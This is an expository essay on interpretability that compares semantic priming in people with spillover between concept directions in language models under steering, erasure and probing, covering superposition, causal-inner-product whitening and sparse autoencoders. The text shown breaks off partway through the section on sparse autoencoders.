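# Associative links between concepts in neural networks and what they mean for steering, erasure and detection

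## Priming in people and concept directions in networks

Semantic priming occurs when people process a word faster, or are more likely to process it, after a related word than after an unrelated one. Psychologists have measured it since the early 1970s and use it to study how memory links concepts. Priming can be compared to an effect in large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers can find a pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept such as truthfulness, then strengthen it, remove it or use it to detect the concept. Doing so can also affect concepts they didn't intend to change. Spillover is any effect on one concept of activating, steering, erasing or detecting another.

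### The basic experiment

Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971), in *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, gave twelve high-school students a task that did not ask about meaning. Two strings of letters appeared on a screen, one above the other, and the student pressed "yes" if both were English words and "no" otherwise. Some strings were pronounceable non-words such as MARB, made by changing a letter in a real word. Half of the real-word pairs were associates, such as BREAD–BUTTER and NURSE–DOCTOR, taken from norms that record the words people most often give in reply to a cue. The experimenters shuffled the same words to make the other half, such as BREAD–DOCTOR and NURSE–BUTTER, so differences in word length or frequency could not explain a difference in response speed.

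Students took 855 milliseconds on average to accept an associated pair and 940 to accept an unassociated one. The gap was 85 milliseconds (standard error 19), and eleven of the twelve students showed an effect of more than 30 milliseconds. In a second experiment, another twelve students judged whether the two strings were of the same kind, both words or both nonwords, and the gap was 117 milliseconds. Meyer and Schvaneveldt suggested that memory stores associated words close together. Looking up one word might then excite its neighbours, or the search might just have a shorter distance to travel to the next word, as on a magnetic tape, but they could not tell from their data which explanation was right.

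Most later experiments show the first word (the prime) before the second (the target), time only the response to the target, and find smaller effects. *Measuring the Semantic Priming Effect Across Many Languages* (Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues), the largest study so far, analysed 25,163 participants in 19 languages and found that responses were about 31 milliseconds faster on average after a related prime. An earlier English-language project with 1,661 target words had found an advantage of 23 to 25 milliseconds.

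The average priming effect is well established, but the strength of any single link is much harder to measure. Buchanan and colleagues split their trials into random halves and compared the priming scores from the two halves. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, reliability was 0.56 for individual words and 0.08 for individual people. Anyone who compares the links in a network with human ones, pair by pair, has to account for this noise in the human data.

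A reaction time is also indirect evidence of a stored link. If the target follows the prime by about 300 milliseconds or more, people have time to guess the target, according to the review by Mangat, Taikh and colleagues (2026), *The influence of prime characteristics in semantic priming*. Once the target has appeared, they can also notice that it is related to the prime and take this as a hint that it is a real word. Both strategies produce priming, and neither requires that reading "bread" affected the memory of "butter" before "butter" appeared.

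### Association and similarity in meaning

Priming between "bread" and "butter" is easy to demonstrate but hard to explain, because the two are linked in two ways. They often appear together, both in speech and at meals, and they are both foods.

Concepts are associated when they occur together or bring each other to mind. "Stork" and "baby" are associated because of a folk tale, though the bird and the infant have little in common. Concepts are similar in meaning when they share properties. Goats and sheep, for example, are both hoofed, grazing farm animals.

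Psychologists measure association by giving people a cue word and counting the replies. The share of people who answer "baby" to "stork" is the pair's forward strength, and the share who answer "stork" to "baby" is its backward strength. These can be very different, since "stork" readily brings "baby" to mind but many other words are likelier replies to "baby" than "stork" is. Researchers measure similarity by counting the properties that two concepts share, or by comparing the contexts in which two words appear across a large body of text. Comparing contexts does not cleanly separate similarity from association, because words that often appear together also tend to appear in similar contexts. This matters for language models because they learn from text, which reflects both.

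Researchers disagree about whether association alone can produce automatic priming. Mangat and colleagues describe a meta-analysis that found priming from shared meaning but none from association alone. They also describe a later review that reexamined those experiments along with others and found strong evidence for priming from association too. The question is hard to settle partly because most strongly associated words also share properties, so few word pairs can test association alone.

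### How a language model holds a concept

Researchers can't time a language model's key presses as they can a person's, so they test for priming by comparing the probabilities the model gives to words. In *Semantic Priming in GPT*, Colombi and Strapparava gave GPT-4o mini sentences with a gap, such as "The Ferrari finished six places … the Mercedes", each preceded by a single word. For this sentence, they compared the probability of "above" in the gap after the related prime "below" and after the unrelated prime "postage". Priming appeared in the cases where they could recover both probabilities, but it was no longer significant once they filled in the 40 percent of values that were missing. Even a clear result would describe only the model's output. Testing whether concepts are linked inside the model requires looking at its internal activity.

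A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately, and both add their output to the vector. The vector at a token after a given layer, usually written h, is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the blocks have added so far. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses three models with 32 to 48 layers and vectors of several thousand numbers.

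Because attention mixes in the context, the vector for "bank" in a sentence about a river differs from the one in a sentence about a loan. Earlier systems gave each word one fixed vector, as Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, explains in tracing the history. Those fixed vectors nevertheless supplied the idea on which most current work rests. The step from "queen" to "king" turned out to be nearly the same as the step from "woman" to "man":

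king − queen ≈ man − woman

One direction in the space seemed to represent maleness, whatever word it started from. The linear representation hypothesis extends this to language models, proposing that they represent many concepts as directions in their internal activity, called concept directions. Moving h along one of them makes the concept more or less present. Researchers usually assume that each feature, meaning any property a network represents internally, has its own direction, but this is not always true. Braun studied 36 behaviours in one Llama model and concluded that steering is unreliable when a single straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

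The degree to which two directions v and w align is their cosine similarity:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

The dot product v · w multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for orthogonal directions (those at right angles) and −1 for opposite ones. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.5 would be a substantial overlap. Psychologists use the same measure on word vectors. Buchanan and colleagues used it to choose their related pairs, which averaged 0.55 in English, and kept their unrelated pairs below 0.15.

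Cosine similarity is the same from "stork" to "baby" as from "baby" to "stork", whereas people's free associations are stronger one way than the other. If links in a network are also stronger one way, the angle between two concept directions cannot fully explain them.

### Finding a direction

The commonest way to find a concept direction is to subtract averages. A researcher collects two sets of text that contrast in the concept, for example harmful requests and harmless ones, runs the model on all of them, and records h at the last token of each text after a chosen layer. If μ₁ is the average vector of the first set and μ₀ that of the second, the direction is

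v = μ₁ − μ₀

usually scaled to length 1. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* and many other works call this the difference of means. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) also describes a route that needs no contrasting texts. The last step in a model turns h into a score for every possible next token, and the weights for a token such as "Unfortunately" are themselves a direction, the one that makes the token likelier. Since that word often opens a refusal, its weights can serve as a rough direction for refusing.

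Subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets of text, including unwanted ones. If the harmful requests also happen to be angrier, some anger ends up in the direction for harm. Part of what looks like a link between two concepts in the network may therefore come from the researcher's choice of examples. Braun derived steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt, and the vectors pointed in distinctly different directions but performed about equally well. In a separate experiment, Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, obtained a second direction from a complementary set of items, and it had a cosine of 0.82 with the first. The two directions were close but well short of identical, so the figure is a useful comparison for any claim that the directions of two *different* concepts overlap.

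### Steering, erasure and probes

Activation steering adds a concept direction to the model's internal activity while the model runs. In its simplest form,

h' = h + αv

where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes away from the concept. The vector shifts in proportion to α, but behaviour need not. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, modelled steering as a change in how probable a concept is for the model before it has seen any evidence. On this account, which predicted the behaviour of the models they tested closely, a slight increase in strength can tip a model abruptly from one way of answering to another. A graded link between two concepts might therefore look all-or-nothing to someone who watches only the answers.

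Concept erasure removes a concept from a model's representations or from what it can produce. The simplest version subtracts the part of h that lies along the direction. For a v of length 1,

h' = h − (h · v)v

The dot product h · v measures how far h extends along v. Subtracting the component of h along v gives h', and h' · v is exactly zero. Later blocks could add the concept back, so directional ablation, as *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes it, repeats the subtraction at every token and layer. Other methods change the model's weights instead.

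A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from the internal activity. A linear probe computes a score,

h · r + b

where r is a direction and b shifts the threshold. Above zero, the probe counts the concept as present.

Jalal-Kamali tested detection, steering and erasure on one Llama model. Using activity from before the answer began, a probe predicted which of two ways the model would respond with an accuracy of 0.87. Adding the corresponding direction raised the rate of the behaviour from 0 to 86 percent, and erasing that direction cut the natural rate by more than half. Adding a random direction of equal length had no effect, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the result.

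The directions r and v can differ, though researchers often reuse a probe's direction for steering. Sadeghi and Becker tested this practice for truthfulness and sentiment by comparing a range of directions, each at a strength that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the direction that detected the concept best was not the one that steered it best. A good probe has to give less weight to directions in which texts of the same class vary a lot, because that variation makes its score noisier. Steering worked better with directions closer to the plain difference of means. Two concepts may therefore overlap more in their probe directions than in their steering directions, or the reverse, so overlap between two probes is only weak evidence about the effects of steering.

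### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that a network had only two dimensions and held two concepts, bread and butter, along these directions of length 1:

bread: v = (1, 0)

butter: w = (0.5, 0.87)

The bread and butter directions have a cosine of 0.5. If a text is only about butter, h could be twice the butter direction, or (1, 1.73). The dot product of h with each direction gives a reading of that concept. The butter reading is correctly 2, but the bread reading is 1 even though the text is not about bread.

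| | Vector | Bread reading | Butter reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | (1, 1.73) | 1 | 2 |
| After steering toward bread with α = 2 | (3, 1.73) | 3 | 3 |
| After erasing bread | (0, 1.73) | 0 | 1.5 |

Steering toward bread raises the butter reading by 1, which is α times the cosine. Erasing bread reduces the butter reading by a quarter. A probe for bread with r = v and b = −0.5 scores 0.5 on the original vector, so it detects bread in a text that has none. If the cosine were 0.1 instead of 0.5, steering would raise the butter reading by 0.2, and the initial bread reading would be 0.2, too low to trigger the probe. With a cosine of 0, there would be no spillover.

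In the example, the overlap is easy to avoid. The direction (0.87, −0.5) is at right angles to butter and still has a cosine of 0.87 with bread. Steering along it raises the bread reading without changing the butter reading, and a probe along it gives butter alone a score of zero before the threshold is applied. A real model represents many more concepts, so a direction chosen to avoid one may overlap with others. Removing the part of the bread direction that overlaps with butter loses nothing if that part was noise, but if it reflected something the two concepts share, such as being food, the new direction no longer represents quite the same concept.

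The arithmetic covers only the immediate effect of the change at one layer. Later layers process the altered vector further and can connect bread with butter even if the two directions are orthogonal.

### Three explanations of spillover

The question is whether activating one concept in a network also activates related concepts, more strongly the closer they are, and if so, why. One example is the reading of 1 for bread in a text about butter, which can be explained in three ways.

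One explanation is that related concepts overlap because their meanings do, which would make the reading correct. Butter shares properties with bread, so a network that represents both well will give them partly the same direction.

Another possibility is that the concepts are separable and the reading is wrong. The error arises because the network packs more features into its vectors than they have dimensions (superposition), or because the researcher's contrasting texts mixed the two concepts.

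One view borrows from psychology the theory of spreading activation, in which activity passes from one concept to others along weighted links. On this view, the network learns from text that bread goes with butter, and it activates one concept when it processes the other, whatever the angle between their directions.

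## The view that related concepts overlap because their meanings do

A network with enough dimensions could avoid this kind of spillover by giving every concept a direction at right angles to all the others. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) described networks in which each item is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many items. They noted that orthogonal patterns would keep the items from interfering with one another but would also stop the network from generalising, and the case for treating overlap as part of a concept starts from that loss.

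Suppose such a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Learning changes the connections that lead out of the units active for "chimpanzee". If the pattern for "gorilla" uses many of the same units, these changes also make the network rate gorillas as more likely to like onions. Most people would make the same guess. If the two patterns were orthogonal, learning about chimpanzees would not change the network's output for gorillas.

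Further training can still correct the guess. Hinton and colleagues divided each ape's pattern into a part common to all apes and a part specific to its species. Learning that chimpanzees like onions at first changes the connections from both parts, because the training so far has not shown whether this holds for apes in general. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections weaken the connections from the common part, leaving the fact linked mainly to the part specific to chimpanzees.

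They use "interference" to mean generalisation that does harm, for example when the task is to memorise unrelated facts. Sharing units works well if the right response to an item is close to the average of the right responses to its neighbours. An edible mushroom and its poisonous lookalike don't meet this condition, because one should be eaten and the other avoided.

### Priming through shared features

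Psychologists have used the same idea to explain why "dog" primes "cat". In their models, a concept is a pattern over units that can each stand for a feature, such as having fur or four legs. Reading "dog" moves the network into the pattern for dogs, so if "cat" comes next, many units are already in the right state. Lerner, Bentin and Shriki (2012), in *Spreading Activation in an Attractor Network With Latching Dynamics*, add that a settled pattern resists change, so the network reaches a new pattern faster when fewer units have to switch.

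*Semantic and Associative Priming in a Distributed Attractor Network* (Plaut, 1995) describes a concept as active to the degree that it overlaps with the current pattern. "Cat" is therefore already partly active once the network has settled on "dog", and no activity has to cross a link between them. This fits the finding that closer primes produce more priming but do not make it start any earlier, which is hard to explain if activity needs time to travel.

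Overlap is also the same in both directions, so the idea can be tested by swapping primes and targets. *An attractor model of lexical conceptual processing* reports an experiment that did this with concepts similar in meaning, and priming was nearly the same in both directions for both the model and the human subjects. In another experiment, priming depended on how similar the two concepts' features were, not on whether they belonged to the same category.

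Researchers usually build the overlap into such models by hand. A language model has to learn it from text, so the account must also explain why training would produce overlapping directions.

### Interference that helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found one in a network small enough to analyse fully. They took a large collection of Wikipedia text, dropped very common words such as "the", kept the 10,000 most frequent of the rest, and cut the text into chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs. They recorded which of these words appeared in each chunk as a list of 10,000 ones and zeros, called a bag of words because it ignores word order.

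They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and tries to rebuild the original from them. Each word i has a direction wᵢ in the compressed space, and the network represents a chunk as the sum of the directions of the words in it. To rebuild word i, it takes the dot product of that sum with wᵢ, adds a constant bᵢ called the bias, and replaces any negative result with zero. The last operation is known as a ReLU. If fᵢ is 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent, the network's reading of the word is

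f̂ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ )

The first term is the signal from the word itself, and the sum is the interference from all the other words in the chunk. This interference is the same quantity that gave a reading of 1 for bread in a text about butter. Here, though, nobody chose contrasting texts to find the directions, so any overlap comes from the network and its data.

The standard account of superposition treats interference as noise that the network must keep small and filter out. This makes sense if words occur independently, because the other words then carry no information about whether a given word is present. But in real text, related words tend to occur together. A text that mentions Christmas is more likely than most to mention December, so interference from "December" in the reading for "Christmas" tends to occur when that reading should be high.

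### "December" and "Christmas"

Suppose that the directions for "December" and "Christmas" each have a squared length of 0.7 and that their dot product is 0.3. If we ignore the bias for now and a text contains both words, the reading for each is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0, which is correct. If the text contains only "December", the reading for "December" is only 0.7, and "Christmas" still has a reading of 0.3 although it is absent.

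A bias of −0.3 removes this false reading, because 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. Weaker interference would give a negative number, which the ReLU would turn into zero. But the bias also lowers the correct readings.

| Words in the text | "Christmas" reading without bias | "Christmas" reading with a bias of −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| "December" and "Christmas" | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Only "Christmas" | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Only "December" | 0.3 | 0 |

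The network could make up the loss by lengthening both directions to a squared length of 1 while keeping their dot product at 0.3. With both words present, "Christmas" would then have a reading of 1 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 1.0 again. But this requires larger weights, and the bias cancels the entire 0.3 that "December" adds.

Whether overlap reduces error depends on how often the words occur together. Two orthogonal directions of the same length as the overlapping ones, also without a bias, give 0.7 for each word that is present and 0 for each word that is absent. When both words are present, the squared errors of the two readings add up to 0.18 for the orthogonal pair and zero for the overlapping pair. When only one word is present, they add up to 0.09 for the orthogonal pair and 0.18 for the overlapping pair. Overlap therefore gives a lower average error if texts with both words are more than half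 as common as texts with just one of them.

The trained network behaved much like this. Prieto and colleagues found a reading of only 0.2 for "Christmas" when it was the only word in the input. Related words such as "December" and "Day" brought the reading closer to 1, and interference improved it in 81 percent of the test chunks that contained "Christmas". When the related words appeared without "Christmas", the bias and the ReLU suppressed the false reading. The same suppression explains why "Christmas" scored so low without its usual related words.

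The network had in effect learned to infer some rarer words almost entirely from the words around them. It recovered almost none of the variation in "Beatles" or the band members' surnames when each word appeared alone, but more than half of it in real text.

### Why compression favours overlap

Overlap also saves on weights. To read a word correctly while filtering out interference, the network needs a direction with a squared length of about 1. The squared weights for d words then add up to about d. Correlated words allow a cheaper solution. Suppose that the words vary together so regularly that m underlying patterns account for all the variation, where m is the number of dimensions in the compressed space. A network without a ReLU can then rebuild every word exactly, and the interference on word i is

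(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ

where fᵢ is now measured from the word's average. Interference supplies precisely the part of the reading that the word's own direction leaves out, like the 0.3 that "December" added to 0.7. In this solution, the squared weights of all the words add up to m instead of d. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions that is 200 instead of 10,000, so an average word would contribute 2 percent of its own reading and the others would contribute the rest.

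Real text is less regular than this, so the bias and the ReLU still have some error to remove. But two common conditions push a network toward the solution that needs fewer resources: a tight bottleneck, where m is much smaller than d, and weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights.

Prieto and colleagues showed that the same correlations in the data can produce different geometries, depending on the number of dimensions in the bottleneck. They used artificial data in which twelve "months" tended to occur with their neighbours in the calendar. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the months in a circle that matched their correlations. With six to ten, it placed them in pairs of opposite directions, so that one month pushed its partner's reading below zero and the ReLU removed the error. With twelve, it gave every month its own orthogonal direction.

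### Clusters and the circle of months

In the Wikipedia network with 200 dimensions, the directions formed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports terms. The cluster of scientific words contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but weight decay restored them.

Even words that the network recovered poorly sat in the right cluster. The network had grouped them by the words they appeared with before it had enough capacity to tell them apart from their neighbours. A concept direction may therefore sit near related concepts but carry little information about its own concept, so its position doesn't prove that the network represents the concept accurately.

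The months also formed a circle when the data came from real text. "January" occurs with "December" and "February" more often than with "August", and plotting the months along their two main patterns of variation in the data gives a ring in calendar order. The learned directions had the same shape, with "Christmas" and "summer" lying toward the months they occur with. A decoder without a ReLU recovered 98 percent of the variation in which months were present, although no two months were orthogonal. The months together added almost nothing to the reading for "Christmas", because the other months' contributions cancelled that of "December".

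Clusters and circles also appeared with a second collection of web text and in a small transformer trained to report which words had occurred so far. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models.

Even in the Wikipedia network, overlap of this kind explained only part of how words were represented. In a version with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to a set standard, but another 4,073 needed a non-linear one. Prieto and colleagues leave open when one mechanism dominates the other. A bag of words also lacks grammar, word order and most of what a language model has to represent.

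Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) name the two kinds of overlap in *Spectral Superposition*. Structural interference occurs when related features share dimensions because the network has to represent how they relate, as with the order of the days of the week. Incidental interference occurs when unrelated features, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, share dimensions because they rarely appear in the same text. Removing incidental interference would make the representation cleaner, but removing structural interference would lose information such as Monday's position between Sunday and Tuesday.

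### How far the data determine the overlap

If overlap reflects the data, networks that start from different random weights should arrange their features the same way. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained ten small networks on each of several kinds of artificial data and compared the cosines between their features. When the features were strongly correlated across the whole set, agreement between networks was 0.80 to 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the features were uncorrelated, it was 0.17 to 0.18. But correlations can determine an arrangement without bringing features closer together. In data where each feature was correlated with only one other, the two became orthogonal.

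Prieto and colleagues gave their network only co-occurrence information, so its geometry may have nothing to do with meaning in the sense of shared properties. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) help to connect co-occurrence with meaning in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They found that how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them, proved that this arranges the months in a circle in word vectors, and matched the prediction to large language models.

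They also removed every sentence that mentioned two months. The circle remained, provided that the word vectors had a moderate number of dimensions. They attribute this to a hidden variable that controls the statistics. For the months, this would be the time of year, which also affects how often each month appears with words like "snow" or "harvest". "January" and "February" can end up close together because they appear with similar words, even if they never appear in the same sentence. This is much closer to similarity in meaning than a count of how often the two months appear together would be.

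*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries. For example, if transposing chords or turning major chords into minor ones does not change the statistics of chords, the learned vectors should reproduce the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement of keys in music theory.

### What should happen if the view is right

If this view is right, spillover should vary in strength, as in the bread and butter example. It should be stronger between concepts that are closer in meaning and appear together more often in the training text, and models trained on similar text should show similar spillover. Some spillover should be negative, since some months must lower the reading for "Christmas" if all twelve nearly cancel out.

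The overlap should also be hard to remove without losing information. A probe for bread could avoid butter because there were only two concepts in two dimensions. With 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, no set of probes can do this for all the words at once. Removing the contribution of neighbouring words from a word like "Beatles" would leave very little for a probe to read. Removing the overlap from a steering direction for chimpanzees would likewise remove whatever marks them as apes.

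### What overlap leaves unexplained

Overlap is symmetric, so it cannot by itself explain one-way links such as the one from "stork" to "baby". The biases can produce some asymmetry. For example, if the overlap were 0.3 and the biases were −0.1 for "baby" and −0.3 for "stork", "baby" would read 0.2 when only "stork" is present, but "stork" would read 0 when only "baby" is present. But each word has only one bias, so the biases cannot make a word respond strongly to one neighbour and weakly to another that overlaps with it equally.

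To deal with the problem, Plaut trained a network on 128 invented words and gave each one an associate from a different category. The associate followed the word on a fifth of the training trials, and no two words were each other's associate. The network learned these transitions and showed much stronger priming for associates than for words with similar features. This accounts for one-way links between associates, but through learned transitions from one pattern to the next rather than overlap.

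Indirect priming is another difficulty for this view. "Lion" primes "stripes", apparently by way of "tiger", although lions have no stripes. Two concepts can each overlap with a third without overlapping with each other. For example, "lion" and "stripes" could each have a cosine of 0.5 with "tiger" and still be orthogonal. Some psychologists reply that "lion" and "stripes" are weakly related, but Lerner and colleagues cite experiments that challenge this.

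A single measure of overlap also cannot distinguish association from similarity in meaning, since "goat" and "sheep" might have the same cosine similarity as "stork" and "baby".

Co-occurrence also does not explain every case of meaningful geometry. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict whether one American city lies north, south, east or west of another, or in a direction between these, using each pair of cities only once so that no two were correlated. The network still learned a map. A linear probe trained on some of the cities could place the others almost exactly, and removing the map coordinates from the network cut its accuracy from 98 to 22 percent. Two cities can therefore have similar directions in the network because the task requires their positions, even if they co-occur no more often than any other pair.

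## The view that concepts are separable and spillover is error

On the separability view, a language model keeps its concepts distinct. Spillover comes either from fitting more features into the model than it has dimensions or from the methods researchers use to find concept directions, so it can occur even between unrelated concepts.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the standard account of the crowding. They suggested that a trained network approximates a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron and few neurons are active at once. The trained network represents the same features in fewer dimensions, which causes interference that the larger network would not have.

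### How superposition works

"Toy Models of Superposition" studied small networks with the same design, including the bias and the ReLU, as the one Prieto and colleagues later trained on Wikipedia. The features were artificial and, in the basic experiments, independent. Each was zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1.

How the network stored five features in two dimensions depended on how sparse the features were. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposites, and at 90 percent it stored all five as a pentagon.

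Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, and the other pairs have a cosine of −0.81. Suppose each direction has a squared length of 1.45, each bias is −0.45, and one feature is active with a value of 1. Its reading is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, which is correct. Its two neighbours each receive 0.31 × 1.45 = 0.45, which the bias cancels. The other two receive negative interference, which the ReLU sets to zero. Elhage and colleagues explain that a network without a ReLU cannot filter out interference in this way, so it never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

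The filtering fails when two features that aren't neighbours both have a value of 1. They push each other's readings below zero, and the feature between them reads 0.45, so the output omits both active features and includes one that is absent. But if each feature is active in a tenth of inputs, independently of the others, any given pair is active together in only one input in a hundred. Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, as many features of language seem to be. For example, most text does not mention Martin Luther King.

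Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on features that always appeared together. These networks put such features at right angles if there was room and side by side if there wasn't. With two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, the features within each set were nearly orthogonal, so the overlap was between features from different sets. If language models did the same, "bread" would be nearly orthogonal to "butter" and would overlap with concepts that rarely appear in the same text. Prieto and colleagues found the reverse in their Wikipedia network, where words that occur together clustered and their interference was often useful.

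### Room for nearly orthogonal directions

A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually orthogonal directions, but for far more that are nearly orthogonal. The cosine of two random directions is a sum of n small products that average zero and mostly cancel. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* shows that the standard deviation of this cosine is 1/√n, which is 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096.

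Large cosines are rarer still. The chance that the cosine of a random pair is further than ε from zero is at most

2 exp(−nε²/2)

A set of N directions has about N²/2 pairs, so in n dimensions one can choose N directions with every pair within the limit ε as long as N is below exp(nε²/4). In 4,096 dimensions, a limit of 0.1 allows at least 28,000 directions, and a limit of 0.2 allows more than 10¹⁷.

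Small overlaps can still add up if many features are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that about k² log m dimensions are enough for a linear probe to read each of a network's m features to a fixed accuracy while up to k are active, and nearly that many are necessary. Storing more features therefore takes few extra dimensions, but doubling the number active at once takes about four times the dimensions.

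They also proved that concepts can have overlapping directions without interfering. A probe for "cat" has to be nearly orthogonal to the direction that represents "happy", but the directions for "cat" and "happy" can be close together. The earlier probe for bread ignored butter in this way. A model can therefore read two concepts separately even when their directions have a high cosine similarity.

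### Confounded contrasting texts

Even if a model kept two concepts at right angles, a researcher could mix them while looking for a direction. Suppose that a model represents French and maleness along orthogonal directions of length 1. A researcher subtracts the average for English texts from the average for French texts, but 80 percent of the French texts are about men and only 50 percent of the English ones are. The result is

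v = French + 0.3 × male

Steering along v with strength α raises the reading for maleness by 0.3α, and the cosine between v and the male direction is 0.29. The overlap would disappear if both sets of text had the same share of men.

Confounding of this kind can easily look like association. Texts about one concept tend to mention related concepts, so a carelessly chosen set of texts brings in the same neighbours that a theory of linked concepts would predict. Braun derived vectors from seven types of prompt. They pointed in different directions, but a behaviour that was hard to steer with one tended to be hard to steer with the others. Braun compared how well the vectors steered the intended behaviour, so it remains open whether the differences between them affected other concepts.

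### Whitening and the causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed a way to avoid such confounds. They take pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen", and average the differences between the vectors that the model uses to score those words as its next output. A set of French texts may be mostly about men, but "king" and "roi" differ in language and not in sex.

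They also questioned using ordinary cosines. A model scores each possible next word by the dot product of h with the word's vector γ. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix and every h by that matrix's inverse transpose leaves all the scores the same but can change the angles between the word vectors. Two models could therefore give identical output even if the vectors for "bread" and "butter" overlap in one and are orthogonal in the other.

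Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue more generally that a quantity that can change while the model's function stays the same is a property of the coordinates, not of the model. They show that this rules out ordinary cosines between the vectors that attention blocks use to match tokens as properties of the model. The same change of coordinates leaves h unchanged, so it does not rule out cosines in h.

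Park and colleagues choose the coordinates using a causal inner product, a replacement for the dot product under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and sex are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of the two. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable, because one word cannot be changed in both ways at once.

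To find one, they assume that separable concepts are unrelated across the vocabulary. Learning that a randomly chosen word is French, for instance, reveals almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to the formula

⟨v, w⟩ = vᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ w

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how much they vary along each dimension and how far the dimensions vary together. Using the formula is equivalent to whitening the space, which means shrinking the directions in which the words vary a lot and stretching the others until the variation is equal in all directions.

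Suppose that the vocabulary has only the four royal words, and that the step from male to female is (1, 0) and the step from English to French is (0.5, 0.87). The cosine between the steps is 0.5, and the words form a slanted rhombus:

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| English | king (0, 0) | queen (1, 0) |
| French | roi (0.5, 0.87) | reine (1.5, 0.87) |

Whitening shortens the long diagonal and lengthens the short one until the rhombus becomes a square and the two steps are at right angles. The matching steering direction for sex is Cov(γ)⁻¹v, which here points along (0.87, −0.5). Adding it to h makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the odds between English and French.

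Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. After whitening, most pairs were nearly orthogonal, while related concepts such as verb endings still overlapped. In this model, most separable concepts were already nearly orthogonal by ordinary cosine similarity, but in the smaller Gemma 2B, only the whitened measure reflected how the concepts relate in meaning. The method needs concepts that a single output word can express, which excludes truthfulness, and they did not extend it to the middle layers, where researchers usually steer.

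### What whitening may discard

Critics reply that whitening can make concepts look separate when they aren't. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* applied whitening to emotion words in Gemma 2B, and joy was nearly orthogonal to sadness. One would expect opposites to have a negative cosine, so that steering away from sadness moves the model toward joy. Nonsense categories of unrelated objects and untrained word vectors showed the same orthogonal pattern.

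If a space has at least as many dimensions as there are words, whitening can make all the word vectors orthogonal to each other, regardless of what the words mean. Real vocabularies have too many words for this, but even random directions are nearly orthogonal in a space with thousands of dimensions. A cosine near zero after whitening is therefore weak evidence that the model represents two concepts separately.

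The overlaps that remain after whitening are harder to dismiss as error. In LLaMA-2, the change from English to French overlapped little with the change from French to Spanish before whitening but a lot afterward, as one would expect, since both changes involve French. So whitening can reveal relations of meaning that ordinary overlap misses.

Associations are at more risk. Bread and butter can each appear without the other, so the rule would probably count them as separable and make them orthogonal, however often they occur together. If the model uses the association between them, whitening would hide a real link.

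### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without word pairs or contrasting texts. It is a second network that rewrites h as a sum of a few features from a dictionary much larger than the number of dimensions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give the usual objective. In the notation used here, feature i is active to the degree

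zᵢ = ReLU(h · eᵢ)

and training minimises

‖h − Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λR(z)

The encoder direction eᵢ detects the feature, and the decoder direction dᵢ, which has length 1, adds it to the reconstruction of h. The first term of the objective is the reconstruction error. The second term penalises activity, often by summing the zᵢ, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Another version keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

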